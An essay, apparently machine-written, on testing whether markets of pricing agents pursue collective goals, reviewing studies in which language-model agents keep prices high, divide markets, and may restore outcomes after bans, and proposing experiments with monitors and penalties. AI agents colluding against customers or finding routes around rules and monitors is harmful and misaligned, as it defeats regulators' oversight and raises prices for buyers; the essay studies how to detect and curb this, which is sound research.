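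A lack of sacrifice is little evidence against a collective goal. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a common type of learning program called an *actor-critic* system. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is accuracy. The other part, the actor, picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Together they choose the action that brings the most real reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single agent maximising the real reward predicts the pair's choices, even after changes to the environment. The pair therefore has a goal that neither part has, even though neither part gives up anything for it.

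### New agents and missing rewards

Suppose the twenty owners replace their programs one at a time, and the margin recovers after each replacement. A collective goal would predict this recovery, much as a company's aims can outlast its employees. Separate incentives also predict it, because each new program faces the same customers, rivals and rewards as the old one. Critch's processes survive a change of members in the same way. The recovery is about equally likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observer should hardly change their mind.

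Replacing all twenty programs at once helps to locate the cause. If the margin returns, the market's rules or the owners' settings probably explain it. If it doesn't, the old programs may have learned something about one another that they could have taught to newcomers that arrived one at a time, for instance by punishing any that undercut them. That would still fit separate incentives, because each program may have been responding to the threat of punishment. The test can mislead if the replacements are copies of the old programs or run on the same language model.

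Taking away the rewards is more informative. Suppose that, from the day of the ban, the marketplace keeps everything a seller earns above a 20% margin. A seller who prices above that margin would lose customers and gain nothing. The margin should then stay near 20% if sellers are responding to separate incentives, but recover anyway if they have a collective goal.

But programs may keep doing what used to be profitable. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that most programs trained with rewards change their policy only if somebody retrains them in a different environment. Once its training has finished, such a program doesn't respond to new rewards, so the sellers' programs could keep running low-price weeks for months after those weeks stopped being profitable.

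Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a *non-trivial* agent if none of its members would change its decision rule whatever happened elsewhere. A non-trivial agent is one whose own rule changes in at least some circumstances. One of the conditions is that the description of the group must distinguish situations that its members respond to differently. A market of programs that nobody retrains therefore can't count as a collective agent in this sense, however consistently its margin returns.

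The observer should wait until owners have retrained their programs, or retrain copies in a simulation. The observer should also check for rewards that the marketplace missed. For example, if sellers expect the levy to end next year, keeping rivals from undercutting them in the meantime may still be profitable.

### One outcome returns and an equally useful one does not

Suppose each seller earns an extra €2 an order from high charger prices and another €2 from a delivery surcharge that they all add. The marketplace then bans automatic matching of both prices and surcharges on the same day, and both sources of income disappear. If the sellers are responding to separate incentives, both should recover to a similar extent, because they were worth the same to every seller. If the network's goal is a high margin on the chargers themselves, only that margin should recover.

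Two outcomes can be equally beneficial to firms but not equally difficult to restore. A firm may detect a rival's price cut within a day because its own sales drop, but take weeks to detect a change in surcharges. The analyst would have to show that restoring prices is about as difficult as restoring surcharges, which is hard to do from outside the firms.

It's also easy to choose the goal after seeing the result. If each of two outcomes has an even chance of returning, independently of the other, exactly one will return half the time, and somebody can then call that one the goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on AI systems, lists five properties that a literature review by Adam Shimi and others found in accounts of goal-directed behaviour. One is a restricted space of possible goals, because almost anything can look goal-directed if the observer may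 pick any goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give an extreme case. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is consistent with every possible behaviour, so attributing that goal to a system can't be proved wrong but doesn't help predict what the system will do. Naming the goal before the rule changes avoids this problem.

### When a model of separate incentives fails

An analyst could use data from before the ban to estimate what each seller would gain from each possible response to it, and then publish a prediction. Suppose each seller in the group would earn the most by joining a shared pricing service, but low-price weeks would raise the average margin across all sellers more, which might happen because sellers outside the group benefit without taking part. The analyst would then predict that the group will join the service if its members follow separate incentives, and use low-price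 weeks if they pursue a collective goal.

If the sellers choose low-price weeks, the model of separate incentives has failed. But it may have failed because it left something out, as Siemroth's model of petrol stations may have done. For example, the charger analyst might have underestimated the cost of connecting to the service. The failure supports a collective goal only if a model of that goal, fitted to the same data with no more adjustable parameters, predicted the actual route in advance.

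Jørgensen and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulation where a thousand citizens live in five countries and each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. They trained the model on 1,000 such changes and tested it on 500 others, comparing it with a baseline that always predicted the level from before any change.

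| How each country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting best, then the level with the highest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens followed their own preferences under all three procedures. The procedure for combining their choices determined whether the country behaved like an agent, so changing it could create or remove a collective agent without changing the citizens.

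The simulation also shows that a group can pass this test for collective agency even when its members' separate incentives explain everything it does. A model of all 1,000 citizens would predict the pollution levels at least as well as the model of five countries, because such a model produced the data. The country model is useful because it is simpler, or because nobody can observe every citizen. The stricter standard requires a collective goal to explain the network's behaviour better than its members' own goals do, and none of the five countries has a collective goal by that standard.

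Members that share a goal can fail the test as well. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and they receive nothing if their choices differ. If they start at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 and 1. The pair therefore doesn't behave like one agent, even though its members want exactly the same thing. (It would if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would then adapt.)

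A real network that stays stuck at an outcome it could leave through a simple joint move is probably not acting as one agent. A likely example is the European traders who lost their busiest dark pool and did not gather in another.

### What would count as a goal?

Even a tenfold observation doesn't settle what it would mean for a market to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the least demanding answer. In what he calls the *intentional stance*, we predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He thinks we are justified in attributing them when this helps us predict.

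For the charger market, "the market wants a 30% margin" predicts that the margin will recover after the next ban, but not how. "Each program wants revenue for its owner" also predicts a recovery, and may also predict how it will happen. Someone who sees only the monthly average might still find the first description more useful, because they lack the data to use the second. By Dennett's answer, we can therefore say that the market has a goal, but that claim may depend on how little else we know.

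MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid I_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $U$ is the goal under test.
- $D$ is a decision, $I_D$ is the information available for it, and $n_D$ is the number of options.
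- $\pi^*$ is a model of a system that pursues $U$ with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum picks the degree of success that fits best.

The measure is how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based model has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because helping and harming the supposed goal count equally.

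An analyst could treat each move of the charger market's margin as a choice between up and down. If nine of twelve moves go up, the log score is about 0.13 per move, or 1.57 in total, which means the goal-based model makes the data about 4.8 times as likely as a coin flip does. That figure overstates the evidence, because the analyst fitted the rate of three quarters after seeing the moves. The coin flip also represents random movement, whereas the competing explanation for the market is separate incentives. If a model of twenty self-interested programs also predicts that three quarters of moves will go up, the ratio between the two explanations is 1, and the observer's 5% stays at 5%. To separate the hypotheses, the analyst needs to replace the coin flip in the formula with the best available model of separate incentives.

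### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a designed plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

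A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it at the same temperatures. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Similarly, a pricing program may qualify only together with the owner who updates it.

A lasting rule change suits this definition because agents have time to learn about it and adapt, unlike with a forced price cut that lasts a single round.

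The charger market as a whole needs a more specific test, because a week of low prices normally helps both the seller and the market's margin. The marketplace could separate the two effects by giving any seller that runs a low-price week the top search position for the next month. Each seller would then gain by running such weeks as often as possible, but so many cuts would lower the average margin. Programs working for their owners should therefore cut prices more often, while a network whose goal was a high margin should cut them less. If cuts become more frequent, the programs and their owners meet the definition of an agent, but the market doesn't meet it as something that pursues a high margin. If cuts become rarer, the observer has a candidate for the tenfold observation, after ruling out the possibility that the programs hadn't learned about the new reward.

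### Looking for the goal inside the network

All of these tests measure behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* suggests also asking whether we can divide a system into a goal and a process that pursues it. Two programs might solve the same maze, one by systematic search and the other by rules of thumb. A commenter on the essay objects that the two would behave differently in some other maze, so more varied tests could distinguish them. This is a good reason to test a network with several kinds of ban.

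According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit also specify what an agent must have: states that represent the world, states that motivate action, and a capacity to process both and act on them. They think companies, trade unions, governments and universities can meet these conditions. The members of such a group need not share its beliefs or desires.

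The charger market probably doesn't meet the conditions for a collective goal. Each program stores its owner's sales figures and tries to raise its owner's revenue. Although an outsider can calculate the average margin, nothing in the market represents it or favours one level of it over another.

The result changes if all twenty sellers let a shared pricing service set their prices. The service stores every seller's sales figures, its code contains an instruction to keep the average margin at 30%, and it calculates prices to meet that target. Together, the sellers and the service could plausibly meet List and Pettit's conditions. An investigator could find the goal by reading the code, without waiting for a ban. Changing the target would also redirect all twenty sellers at once, which no single edit could do in the original market.

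## How should rule changes be tested on language-model agents?

Researchers can save a simulated market and rerun it from the same point with one rule changed, which they cannot do with German petrol stations or Moltbook. Laboratory studies have shown that language-model agents can keep prices high without being instructed to, and that penalties reduce this more than written warnings do. Nobody seems to have tested whether an outcome blocked by a rule change later returns by other means. The tools for that test exist, but it would need dozens of separate markets, not just many agents.

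### Pricing agents with no instruction to collude

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set the price for one of two firms selling similar products over 300 rounds. Every round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

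If each firm chose its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they warned agents against actions that "undermine profitability", and in the second, they reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. The average price was 1.69 with the second prompt and higher with the first. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with the first prompt, using GPT-5.2, and got an average price of 1.79.

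They also returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for that round's price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. With a sentence about undercutting instead, they fell by 0.038. The researchers erased the agent's original notes in both cases, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. But they changed notes rather than market rules, and recorded only one price after each change, so they did not test whether prices would return to their earlier level.

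*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three ways of lowering prices in the same market, using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the results for the prompt that produced the higher prices, with seven runs per row.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 |
| Written warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 |
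| Penalty that grows with overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 |

The agents never saw the penalty formula, only their reduced profits. So they can probably respond to new rewards without retraining or an announcement, which many older pricing programs can't do. Garra calls the results exploratory because there were few runs. The results come from comparing separate runs under different conditions, so again they don't test for a return.

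### A written ban and enforced penalties

In a *Cournot market*, firms choose quantities, and the total quantity determines the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put language-model agents in such a market with several products and found that the agents divided the market up. In the two-product version, each firm concentrates on one product and faces little competition for it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules could prevent this. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions:

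- no rule at all;
- a written ban on collusion, market division and holding back output, with no penalty attached;
- a program that looked for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

| Result over 90 runs per condition | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
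| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. Under the written ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The fines may not explain all of the improvement, because firms under the penalty system also received notices each round advising them to diversify their products. A fourth condition, with the same advice but no fines, would separate the two effects.

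The score has a more serious limitation, because it measures only how far the firms have divided the market. Two firms could raise prices by each cutting their output of both products equally, and still score 0. If penalties had pushed the agents towards this kind of collusion, the score would not have shown it. The fall in profits makes a complete switch to such collusion less likely, but the fines may account for part of that fall.

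The study shows that collusion was rarer under penalties. But each run kept the same condition throughout, so the study didn't test whether agents that had already divided a market would find another way to keep profits high after a ban.

### Changing a market partway through

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closer to a rule-change test. In a small pilot, five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents played 30 rounds of Fish and colleagues' pricing market. Three of the five markets settled into a range of high prices that the study counts as collusion. The researchers saved all five markets and ran three versions of each for ten more rounds.

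| Version | Rounds in the collusive range, three markets together |
|---|---|
| Both agents stay | 30 of 30 |
| A new agent replaces one | 9 of 30 |
| New agents replace both | 1 of 30 |

Replacing the agents seems to have ended the collusion, but customers did not benefit. The new agents started above the monopoly price, so prices rose out of the collusive range. Thirty rounds from three markets are also much weaker evidence than 30 separate markets would be.

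A second pilot used an auction with five buyers and five sellers. The sellers could chat, and a simulated chief executive pressured them to raise margins. After 20 rounds, the researchers continued each session in four versions: with the pressure in place, with the pressure silently removed, with an announcement that it had ended, and with the pressure removed and the sellers' memories and chat erased. This design tests whether behavior persists after the incentive for it is removed. Testing whether an outcome re-emerges would require keeping the incentive and blocking one way of achieving the outcome.

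### Parallel worlds and simple baselines

A larger simulation could offer agents more routes. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, where agents can talk, trade favours, write code and vote on rules. They ran five copies of the town for 15 days. In four, every agent used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the models. All five had the same roles and starting conditions, but the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population.

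With only one world per model, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from chance. Agents running on the same model also behaved differently in the mixed world, so one can't safely predict a mixed market from a test on one model.

The platform would help researchers test rule changes because it logs every action, can impose a sudden change on the whole population, and lets them switch off live news and weather. They would also have to restrict voting. Otherwise, agents might repeal a ban by a 70% vote, and the behavior it had prohibited would produce the old outcome again.

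In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a game with language-model agents and also with simple programs that had fixed preferences about producing and attacking. Players build industry and military strength, attack their neighbours and use up a shared environment, and everybody loses if the environment runs out. The researchers concluded that the simple programs could partly explain how the language-model agents behaved. Running such programs in a test of re-emergence would show whether the outcome can return without any reasoning by the agents.

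### Building the test

Suppose 25 language-model agents each run a phone-charger shop and are instructed to maximise that shop's profit. A researcher creates 40 copies of this market, or *worlds*, with the same costs, customers, tools and instructions. The worlds will still develop differently, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time.

Before starting, the researcher should check that a single agent with no rivals can find the most profitable price. Fish and colleagues tried this with five models, and only GPT-4 succeeded in all three of its runs. If the agents can't set prices competently, that alone may explain a lasting fall in the margin after a ban.

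All the worlds should use the same dated version of the model. The researcher should also log every prompt and every note an agent writes, since one sentence in a prompt changed prices in both pricing studies. Unlike owners on Moltbook, human operators must not be able to intervene during a run.

In each world, a ban on using rivals' prices starts at a random round between 101 and 150. Random timing prevents an unusually high or low margin from triggering the ban, and it tests the ban at more than one stage of a market's life. The simulation enforces the ban by hiding rivals' prices, because a written request could easily fail, as it did in the Cournot study. If the hiding works, any return to the earlier outcome must happen without the agents using those prices.

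At the chosen round, the researcher saves the world and continues it in six versions for 150 rounds each:

| | Rivals' prices visible | Rivals' prices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep their profits | No change | Ban alone |
| Marketplace takes profit above a 20% margin | Rewards removed | Ban, rewards removed |
| New agents replace all 25 sellers | Agents replaced | Ban, agents replaced |

Within each row, the difference between the two margins is the effect of the ban. The versions without a ban are necessary because replacing agents can change prices by itself, as happened in the *Sticky Collusion* pilot. The second row helps distinguish the effect of a collective goal from that of separate incentives, and the third shows whether a return depends on what the original sellers had learned about each other. Replacements could come from other worlds, so they would know how to set prices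 but would never have met these rivals.

The researcher then repeats the experiment with simple programs in place of the language-model agents. One program might lower its price by 5% after a 20% fall in sales and raise it slowly otherwise. If the margin also returns with these programs, the market's structure and a few fixed rules are enough to explain a return. If it returns only with the language-model agents, their adaptation probably matters, though that doesn't show that they share a goal. The result will depend on which simple rules the researcher chose, so it helps to test several sets.

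The whole experiment would need about a million decisions by language-model agents. Garra spent roughly $100 on about 50,000 decisions, so a million would cost around $2,000 at the same price per decision. Prompts that list 25 sellers' prices would be longer and cost more.

### Decisions to make before the first run

The researcher should publish the outcome to be measured, the measurement dates and the possible routes in advance. The outcome is the average margin across all 25 shops. The early measurement could cover the first ten rounds after the ban, and the late one could cover rounds 131 to 150. The wait matters if agents can see the past 100 rounds, because their records will include results from before the ban until round 100.

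A list of routes might include:

- weeks of low prices that punish undercutting after a drop in sales;
- messages between sellers, if the market allows them;
- a shared service that recommends prices;
- dividing customers or products between sellers.

Each route on the list needs a measurable sign, such as the number of messages that mention a price. The list should also have a category for a margin that returns without any of these signs, because the agents may find a route the researcher missed.

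If the margin seems to have returned through private messages, the researcher can reload the world saved at the start of the ban, block messages as well, and run it again. If the margin now stays down, the messages were probably necessary. If it still returns, the agents either had another way to restore it or never needed the messages.

The researcher also has to choose the equivalence margin in advance, meaning the largest late difference between the banned and unbanned versions that still counts as a full return. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across worlds. With 40 worlds, the standard error is $3/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.47 points. If the return is complete, the test will confirm it about 85% of the time with a margin of 1.5 points, but only about a third of the time with a margin of 1 point. A researcher who needs the 1-point margin should therefore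 plan for about 80 worlds.

### Why worlds are the units

Forty worlds of 25 agents contain 1,000 agents, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Sellers in one world face the same rivals and react to the same price war, so their margins tend to be similar. The *within-world correlation* $\rho$ measures this similarity. It is 0 if sellers in the same world are no more alike than sellers in different worlds, and 1 if they are identical. With $k$ worlds of $m$ agents, the equivalent number of independent agents is

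$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.2, this gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{40 \times 25}{1 + 24 \times 0.2} = \frac{1000}{5.8} \approx 172$$

An analyst who treats all 1,000 agents as independent will report a standard error about 2.4 times too small. Adding agents to the existing worlds hardly helps, while adding worlds does:

| Worlds | Agents per world | Total agents | Equivalent independent agents |
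|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 172 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 192 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 345 |

The correlation could be much higher than 0.2. In Garra's runs without any penalty or warning, the two firms' average prices were usually close together. At a correlation of 0.9, the original 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. A pilot can estimate the correlation, but the simplest approach is to calculate one average per world and analyse those 40 numbers. The six versions of a world share the same past, so the sample is still 40 independent worlds, not 240.

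Forty worlds that all use one model support a claim only about that model. To generalise across models, a researcher has to count each model or pairing as one observation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this in one of their analyses, which reduced 90 runs per condition to six comparisons, all of which showed less collusion under penalties. If the direction of each difference were random, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2/64, or about 3%.

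### A staggered roll-out on a live platform

A platform like Moltbook can't save its network and run it six times, but it can avoid sending a new rule to everybody at once. Suppose it wants to stop posts that promote cryptocurrency in 40 separate communities. It could put them into five random groups of eight and change the rule like this:

| Group | Rule starts in week |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
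| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 25 |

Groups still waiting for the rule change serve as the comparison for those that have changed. The last group waits longest so that analysts can follow each of the others for 12 weeks. In the later weeks only eight communities are still waiting, so estimates of any return to earlier levels will be less precise than estimates of the initial fall.

Owners' private instructions remain unknown, but with random assignment they differ between groups only by chance. The platform should log which version of the rule each agent received and when, and check that its software applies the rule as announced. It should also count promotional posts everywhere on the site, including those that use links or code words to avoid the banned terms.

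Agents that post in several communities could cause spillover between groups. Choosing communities with few members in common reduces this, as does giving all of one owner's agents the same rule. If too many agents belong to more than one community, the platform may have to combine communities into larger units and accept a smaller sample.

### What may not carry over from the laboratory

The pricing and Cournot experiments had two firms in most conditions, while a real marketplace may have hundreds. Coordination is usually harder with more sellers, so the high prices in these studies may exaggerate the problem. But Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices. They cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Testing agents with few ways to communicate may therefore make collusion look easier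 to suppress than it would be in practice.

Real owners can also rewrite instructions, switch models or close a shop. Excluding owners shows what the agents do without human help, but in a real market an outcome may return because of owners' decisions. A researcher could later add simulated owners as a separate condition to measure how much difference they make.

Results can vary between models even in the same market. GPT-4's prices stayed above the competitive level with both prompts, but DeepSeek-V3.1's average price was below it with the second. Fish and colleagues point out that future models may learn from published research on collusion, including their own paper. A model could also learn from a published list of routes, so the researcher should choose one whose training ended before the list came out.
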